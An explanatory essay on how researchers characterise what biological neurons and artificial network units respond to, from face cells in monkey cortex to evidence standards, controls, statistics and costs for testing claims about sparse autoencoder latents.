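Pooling several neurons reduces the effect of noise. In a cricket, four neurons with different preferred directions respond to wind. Butts and Goldman found that one of these neurons, considered alone, was most informative when the wind came from its preferred direction once the noise reached three times the measured level. When all four were considered together, that neuron contributed the most information at its preferred direction only once the noise reached five times the measured level.

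Some tuning curves have no peak. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* also considers neurons whose response rises with the stimulus and then levels off. For these neurons, the "preferred" value depends mostly on the range of stimuli the experimenter tests.

### What face cells respond to

Some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys respond much more to faces than to other objects, and neuroscientists call them face cells. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested whether this name fits by showing people synthetic images that excite such cells.

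They counted a neuron as a face neuron if it passed a threshold on the index

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{r_{\text{face}}-r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{face}}+r_{\text{other}}} > 0.5$$

where both responses are measured above the background rate. With positive responses, this means that faces excited the neuron more than three times as strongly as other objects did. The researchers then evolved images for each neuron using its own responses, as Ponce and colleagues had done. The evolved images excited face neurons about as strongly as faces. One neuron fired 64 spikes per second above background for them and 26 for human faces.

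People online then judged 39 images evolved to activate face neurons and 47 evolved to activate neurons that responded less to faces than to other objects. The image generator can't make realistic photographs, so the researchers also had it imitate photographs of faces as a control.

| Images | People who saw a face | Face-likeness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
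| The generator's imitations of face photographs | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator could clearly make recognizable faces, so its limitations don't explain why people rarely saw faces in the evolved images. When participants described these images in one word, 14 per cent of the answers for face neurons were "monkey" and only 4 per cent were "face". When the researchers asked participants to click on the mouth, the clicks were much more scattered than on photographs of faces.

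Bardon and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to visual features that usually occur in faces, not to faces as a category. They acknowledge that monkeys might see faces where people don't, since the neurons were in monkeys and people judged the images. The name "face neuron" is still informative for natural images, across which a neuron's response had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings of how face-like each image was. It is misleading mainly for images that an optimizer found, which include the stimuli that activate the neurons most.

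A face cell's responses to ordinary objects can also show what it is tuned to. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded how cells in and around *face patches*, the clusters where face cells are common, responded to hundreds of objects. A cell's responses to objects that weren't faces predicted how strongly it favoured faces. They report that colour and simple shape could not explain this relationship. The responses to non-face objects also provided information about the cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not.

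Other findings support the same conclusion. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that objects in which people see faces excite these cells mainly through individual parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt, which don't need to be arranged like a face. Khosla and Wehbe also trained models of the human face area without photographs of people, and nearly all the voxels in those models still favoured faces.

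In March 2026, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, reported that the answer depends on when researchers measure the response. They described each image by 60 numbers $\mathbf{f}$ from an artificial network and modelled a cell's response as

$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}$$

The vector $\mathbf{c}$ is the cell's preferred axis, and images further along it excite the cell more. Each cell had two estimates of this axis, one from 1,525 faces and one from 1,392 other objects. The two estimates should agree if the cell treats faces like any other object, but over the whole response they were almost unrelated.

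Yet between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the axes for faces and for other objects agreed, and both pointed towards faces. The axis for faces then changed abruptly. In one face patch, 62 per cent of cells clearly reversed their tuning for faces along the two main dimensions, while the axis for other objects stayed the same. With enough cells, the researchers could identify individual faces better from the later activity than from the earlier.

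Shi and colleagues conclude that face cells first use a general code to detect a face and then switch to a specialized one to tell faces apart. This would reconcile the general code that Vinken and colleagues found with the older view that face cells are specialized. It also means that a preferred stimulus based on a cell's average response could mix two preferences. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, said in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* that neuroscientists should abandon strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has a fixed response to certain stimuli.

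### Different images with the same response

Even a neuron with fixed tuning can have many equally good preferred stimuli. Complex cells in V1 respond to stripes of a certain orientation at slightly different positions. A standard model of such a cell uses two striped filters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, with one shifted by a quarter of a cycle:

$$r(x) = (w_1\cdot x)^2 + (w_2\cdot x)^2$$

Let the filters have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Then every image $x = \cos\varphi\,w_1 + \sin\varphi\,w_2$ produces the same response:

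$$r(x) = \cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$$

Changing $\varphi$ moves the stripes without changing the cell's response, so the cell has a ring of preferred stimuli. Each shows the stripes in a single position, so someone who saw only one would not know that the position makes no difference.

Karantzas and colleagues saw this pattern in their photographs. For many V1 neurons, the photographs that drew the strongest responses shared an orientation but had the edge in different places. For several V4 neurons, they shared a texture or shape but differed in colour or in the alignment of the texture. These observations were made by eye, but they show why it helps to look at several strong images. If the response stays high when the colour varies, colour probably doesn't belong in the neuron's name.

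The linear model of face cells implies a much larger set of equivalent images. If $\mathbf{d}$ is a change in an image's features at right angles to the preferred axis, then $\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{d}=0$, and

$$\mathbf{c}\cdot(\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{d}) = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}$$

With 60 features, an image could change in 59 independent directions without affecting the response, so two faces could look quite different and still excite the cell equally. Such pairs are useful evidence because a good description of the cell has to fit both images, as the shared curve does for Wang and Ponce's brown surface and bird.

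### What preferred stimuli have got right

Preferred stimuli have still led researchers to discoveries that other methods later supported. Gross and colleagues tried different objects and found cells that respond to faces, and later researchers found that such cells cluster in patches. Shi and colleagues cite work in which electrical stimulation of these patches distorted the appearance of faces but not of other objects. "Face" may poorly describe what excites a single cell, but it led researchers to a part of the brain that contributes to seeing faces.

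Preferred stimuli also pass tests on new recordings, as they did in the mice studied by Walker and colleagues. In the study by Karantzas and colleagues, the strongest and weakest images for neurons in one monkey were also unusually likely to produce extreme responses in models of another monkey's neurons, so the extremes are not accidents of single cells.

These successes mostly concern strong responses, though, and a neuron's responses to ordinary images are harder to predict. Even face-likeness, which has a correlation of 0.44 with the responses of face neurons, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those responses.

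### Which lessons apply to artificial units

The network that Goldin and colleagues fitted to the retinal cells showed the same reversals, so a unit in an artificial network can respond to brightening in one image and to darkening in another without any biological mechanism. These reversals are much easier to check for in a network than in the retina, because a researcher can compute the unit's gradient for any image exactly instead of estimating it by flashing hundreds of checkerboards.

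Artificial units can also have several quite different preferred images, some of which Olah and colleagues' diversity term can find.

Whether the images that activate a unit least are informative depends on the unit. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, such images helped people predict channel activations. An SAE latent is more like the sparse neurons in V1 and V4, because its activation is zero on most inputs. These inputs all tie, so ranking them by activation can't show what suppresses the latent. A researcher could rank them by their pre-ReLU values instead. Karantzas and colleagues note that the vision model DINO has directions with opposite concepts at their two ends, but these directions are patterns across many units rather than single units.

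The argument about noise applies differently to artificial units, whose activations normally have no noise that could hide a small difference. But the slope is still zero at a smooth maximum, so a fully optimized image is a poor starting point for finding out which small changes affect the unit. This is less of a problem for photographs from a dataset, which usually activate the unit far below its maximum.

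Limited sampling is also mainly a problem for neuroscientists. Karantzas and colleagues had to use models to predict neurons' responses and leave out the neurons that the models predicted badly, but researchers can compute an artificial unit's activation directly.

The switch in face cells depends on time, but a network that processes an image in a single pass gives each unit only one activation per image. Shi and colleagues analysed such units and found that the axes for faces and objects were correlated, as expected. But when they simulated a network with recurrent connections, in which units inhibit their neighbours, the axes could reverse. Units in artificial networks with such connections might therefore need a separate description for each stage of their response.

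## What evidence a claim about a feature should require

Researchers can test an artificial unit much more easily than a biological neuron, but the test they need depends on their claim. For example, someone could make any of four claims about the latent in Sharma's aircraft classifier whose top patches show rear landing gear.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Its strongest inputs share landing gear | The top examples, with the dataset and the scoring method stated |
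| It detects landing gear | Correct predictions for new images from the whole activation range, for images that show landing gear, and for near misses that don't |
| It responds because of landing gear | Controlled changes to the image, such as erasing the wheels and leaving the rest of the aircraft |
| The classifier uses it to recognize landing gear | Interventions on the latent, with a measured effect on the classifier's output |

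Testing the detection claim requires both images sampled by activation, which show what the latent responds to, and images chosen for their content, which show what it does not respond to. For a latent named "landing gear", a photograph of a Boeing 737 with its wheels retracted is a useful near miss. The name is wrong if the latent is active on that photograph and inactive on one of an Airbus with its wheels down.

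*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung covers correlations, the middle rung the effects of interventions, and the top rung what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. A description that predicts when a latent is active on new text belongs on the bottom rung, however accurate it is. The last two claims in the table both need interventions, so the ladder doesn't separate them. Erasing the wheels tests what affects the latent, while zeroing the latent tests its downstream effects.

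In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use only out of habit.

### Making a claim that could turn out false

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition, and that this has sometimes led to illusory progress. They accept intuition as a source of ideas, but want researchers to turn each idea into a hypothesis that an experiment could prove wrong.

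A hypothesis about a latent is stronger the more alternatives it rules out. "This latent has something to do with landing gear" rules out almost nothing. "This latent is more active on photographs with landing gear than on photographs without it" could be false, but it might also be true of a latent that responds to Boeing 737s. "Erasing the wheels at least halves the activation, and erasing an equal area of engine lowers it by less than a tenth" would rule out most of the alternatives.

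*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies this standard to debugging, where a researcher claims to have found the internal cause of a model's error. Such a claim would need a stable unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. Causal methods come closer to meeting these requirements than earlier methods, but they often still fall short.

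### Do easily named units matter more?

One intuition behind naming units is that a unit with a clear meaning must be important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this. They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

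Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its strongest class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that is active on only one class scores 1. The researchers then *ablated* each unit, fixing its activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed.

Morcos and colleagues found that, in a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage done by removing it. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They warned that studying highly selective units, or synthesizing the input that most activates one, may be misleading.

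They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general. A unit that responds to fur would score low because many classes of animal have fur, yet its top examples could still be clear.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 per cent. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

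In this study, removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class. The worst of 365 changes will usually look bad even if a unit has no special role, so this measure somewhat overstates how much units matter. But that can't explain a drop as large as the one for waterfalls, and in the examples shown, the damaged classes matched the units' top images. The two studies are therefore compatible, and a claim that the model uses a unit has to state what it uses the unit for.

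Ablation has a further limit. Several units may carry the same information, so removing one does little harm even if the information is essential. It also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added the average selectivity $\mu_{SI}$ to the quantity that training minimizes:

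$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. Discouraging them raised one network's accuracy by over 2 per cent. In another, the researchers cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while reducing accuracy by about 2 per cent. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked that the selectivity had not moved from single units to combinations of them.

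This shows that a network can do well without class-selective units, but such units may still contribute in a network that has them, as the bed unit clearly did. A later study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), found that ablating selective units does more harm early in training than late, so these units may help a network learn and then become less important.

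Work on SAEs has similarly found that interpretability only weakly predicts usefulness. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE on how well descriptions predicted its latents' activations and how well its latents steered the model's text. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

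When Wang and colleagues kept only the latents with the largest effect on the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. This comparison seems to use the improvement from selecting latents instead of the steering score itself, so the change of measure may explain part of the fall. Even the original correlation is too weak to justify inferring a latent's usefulness from the clarity of its examples.

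### Intervening on the unit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, sets out three measurements for a claim that a model uses a component. Let $M$ be the model's performance on the behaviour in question.

$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{M_{\text{without the component}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{component alone}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

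*Specificity* is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose zeroing the landing-gear latent lowers accuracy on Boeing 737s from 80 to 60 per cent, and on four other aircraft by 5 points each. Necessity is then 1 − 60/80, or 0.25, and specificity is 20/(20 + 4 × 5), or 0.5. The survey recommends comparing these results with the effect of removing random components of the same size, because almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy somewhat.

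A latent can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. If amplifying a latent makes a model refuse requests, the model may still normally refuse without using that latent. Joshi and colleagues describe such a latent as a handle for controlling the behaviour, and reserve "the model represents refusal" for cases with further evidence, such as the same effect on new kinds of input. The effect can also depend on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which steering sometimes pushed a model in the opposite direction from the one intended, so a test on a handful of similar prompts is not enough.

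A failed intervention needs checking too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a bug in a steering test on artificial data with known features. The program always pushed a latent in the positive direction, but in one model the latent pointed opposite to the feature. The push moved the output into a range that ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The researchers caught the error because they already knew what the test should show.

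### Four controls

Each control in the table repeats a prediction test with one part removed or replaced. If the score hardly changes, that part wasn't responsible for the score.

| Control | What the researcher does | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Gives people the same questions without the examples or description | The questions give away the answer |
| Shuffled explanation | Gives them another unit's examples or description | Any plausible explanation would have produced the score |
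| Simple heuristic | Applies a fixed rule, such as "choose the copy that shows more of the main object" | Common sense or the layout of the test does the work |
| Randomly initialized network | Repeats the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing | The score reflects the data or the method, not what the network learned |

Earlier experiments show why such controls matter. People in Fel and colleagues' pilot did well without any visualizations, and descriptions of latents from random networks often scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained networks.

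A shuffled explanation is a better control than a missing one because people who receive no examples may put in less effort, whereas people who receive the wrong examples have just as much to look at. The test is stricter if the wrong examples come from a similar latent. If people predict the landing-gear latent as well from examples of engines as from its own examples, they have learned little more from its examples than that it responds to parts of aircraft.

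Chen turns two of these controls into a reporting requirement. Researchers choose in advance a set of simple rules for answering the judge's questions without the explanation, and publish the best rule's score beside the judge's. The judge's score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than the best rule's score and falls to that level or below when the explanations are shuffled.

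### Repeating the measurement

The controls show whether a score means anything, but a meaningful score can still be too unstable to use. van der Ben and colleagues, who found that a new draw of excerpts could reshuffle a ranking of latents, propose a stability check for automatic scores. The researcher runs the evaluation several times, changing one factor, and by default this is the random draw of excerpts. The scores pass if they meet two thresholds:

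- The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between latents, is at least 0.5.
- The lists of top-scoring latents from different runs overlap at least twice as much as random lists would.

The overlap between two lists is the number of latents on both divided by the number on at least one. With few runs, scores can easily reach the overlap threshold by chance. Suppose a researcher scores 250 latents and compares the top ten from two runs. If the lists share a single latent, the overlap is 1/19, about two and a half times the chance level, and the scores pass. But two random lists would share at least one latent about a third of the time. The researcher therefore needs to average over many pairs of runs or use longer lists.

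They also give a checklist of what a paper should report:

- **Corpus:** its name, size and subject matter
- **Sampling:** how many activating examples the researchers used and how they chose them
- **Draws:** how many independent draws they made, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- **Explainer:** the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions
- **Stability:** at least one measure, such as the intraclass correlation or the overlap of top lists

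The list should also include the model that judged the descriptions, which van der Ben and colleagues kept fixed in their experiments. It should include how the researchers chose the inactive excerpts too, because Chen's shortcuts came largely from the way programs had marked those excerpts. Even a complete list would only help readers judge whether a score is repeatable, and a test may be very repeatable even if people can pass it by matching birds with birds.

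Barez and colleagues would also retrain the SAE from a different random start and check whether a similar latent appears. If none does, the original latent may still be useful, but the researcher has less reason to say that it reflects something in the model.

### What to ask people

The same survey proposes four tasks for measuring whether an explanation helps people.

1. **Prediction:** People see the explanation and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.
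2. **Identification:** They look at a model's errors and try to find the cause, with or without the explanation.
3. **Intervention:** They propose a fix based on the explanation, and the researchers measure how often the fix works.
4. **Agreement:** Several people write their own explanation of the same thing, such as a latent's top examples, and the researchers measure how similar the answers are.

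For the prediction task, the survey defines an explanation's usefulness as a difference:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

This builds the no-explanation control into the score. Of the four tasks, agreement gives the weakest evidence about a unit, because people who see the same misleading examples can all write down the same wrong name. Identification and intervention are closer to what engineers need, but they depend on people's debugging skill as well as on the explanation. Barez and colleagues also warn that an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a specialist in another field, or vice versa.

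### A test plan for one latent

Suppose a researcher wants to show that the aircraft latent detects landing gear, responds because of it, and helps the classifier. The plan could run as follows:

1. Write down the claim, and the results that would refute it, before looking at any test images.
2. Collect photographs that played no part in naming the latent. Some come from every part of the activation range, some show many kinds of aircraft with their wheels down, and some show Boeing 737s with their wheels up.
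3. Randomly assign people to see the latent's top examples, another latent's top examples or no examples. Have everyone choose which of two photographs activates the latent more.
4. Erase the wheels from some photographs and an equal area of engine from others, and compare the changes in activation.
5. Zero the latent, measure accuracy for each type of aircraft, and do the same with random latents that are about as active.

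The third step needs a number of trials. With 20 trials, a person who guesses gets at least 15 right with a probability of

$$P(X\geq 15)=\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 2.1\%$$

Someone guessing with a 50 per cent chance of being right each time would score at least 14 out of 20 about 5.8 per cent of the time, so 15 is the lowest score that passes at the usual 5 per cent level. Passing shows only that the person probably wasn't guessing, because a score of 15 is consistent with any true accuracy from about 51 to 91 per cent. Failing is not very informative either, since someone with a true accuracy of 70 per cent would fail about 58 per cent of the time.

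Estimating the accuracy takes many more trials. For a true accuracy $p$ and a margin of error $m$ at 95 per cent confidence, the number is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.05^2}\approx 246$$

for an accuracy of 80 per cent and a margin of 5 points. This assumes that the trials are independent, but answers from one person tend to resemble one another. If each person does 20 trials and those answers have a correlation of 0.05, the number grows by a factor of $1 + 19\times 0.05 = 1.95$, to about 480 trials from 24 people. Using many different photographs matters for the same reason.

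The difference between the groups' scores is less precise than either score. If people with the right examples score 80 per cent and people without examples score 60 per cent, and each group contributes the equivalent of 246 independent trials, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Testing many latents also produces false successes. If a researcher tests 100 uninformative explanations at the 5 per cent level, about five will pass by chance. Under the slightly stricter 15-out-of-20 rule, about two will. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 explanations are good enough for 80 per cent accuracy. About eight of those will pass, along with about two of the useless ones, so roughly a fifth of the successes will be false. Requiring 18 correct answers would remove nearly all the false successes, but also about three quarters of the true ones. Retesting the latents that passed,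 with new photographs, is a better remedy.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, offers a more formal solution for choosing latents that are related to a label, such as whether a film review is positive. For each latent, the method generates a *knockoff*, a fake variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then uses the real latents and the knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives the knockoff, the latent's score is

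$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

Useless latents are as likely to score below zero as above it, so counting the strongly negative scores gives a rough estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. The method selected 129 of 512 latents, with a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries on average, or about 13 of the 129.

That guarantee assumes that the fakes imitate the latents well, and Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution even though some latents are zero on most inputs. The paper also calls the remaining 75 per cent noise or spurious correlations, which is an overstatement because a latent unrelated to sentiment may respond reliably to something else. The method doesn't test whether the latents' names are accurate or whether the model uses the latents.

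### The cost of testing

Barez and colleagues concede that their full set of evaluations is expensive and could be prohibitive in large studies. Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate for Inception V1 implies a cost of roughly 12 cents per response. At that rate, three groups of 480 trials would cost about $180 per latent, or about $77 million for the 425,984 latents of a single language model.

But few conclusions depend on every latent. If a paper's argument rests on three latents, testing people's predictions for those three would cost about $540. If the claim is about an SAE as a whole, the researcher can test a random sample. With a sample of 246 latents, the margin of error for the share that pass is at most about 6 percentage points, whether the SAE has 4,000 latents or 34 million. Researchers can score the remaining latents automatically, as long as nobody treats those latents as having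 passed the same test. Steps 4 and 5 of the plan need no participants, and for an artificial network they cost little more than the computing time.

### Is usefulness the better test?

Some researchers would judge interpretability by practical results instead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are testable stand-ins for a problem that matters, and tries simple methods such as prompting before it develops complicated ones. This avoids a weakness of the tests above, because a latent could pass all of them without being useful to anyone.

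Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real problem. They cite classifiers built on SAE latents that failed when the data changed, and argue that researchers can't predict such failures without knowing what the latents respond to. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, adds that the more researchers optimize for a proxy task, the less well it may represent the real goal.

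A claim that a latent is useful for a task should be tested on that task. For example, a company that wants to use a latent to flag harmful requests should test it on conversations like those its system will handle and compare it with a simple classifier. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the latent's name is accurate. But success on the test wouldn't show that the latent detects harmful requests in general, because it might respond to a writing style that happens to be common in the harmful requests tested.

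Some uses therefore need less evidence than the full plan. Top examples are enough for someone who only wants ideas to test. Someone steering a model needs to measure the effects on the text it produces, including any side effects, but doesn't need an accurate account of what activates the latent. A classifier can combine several latents, so none of them has to match a concept exactly. Editing one piece of a model's knowledge is more demanding because, as Joshi and colleagues note, the editor has to isolate the individual element.

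An auditor who reports that a model has no feature for deceiving users needs the most evidence. Finding no latent with that label doesn't support the report unless the auditor also shows that the same method finds such a feature in models known to have one.
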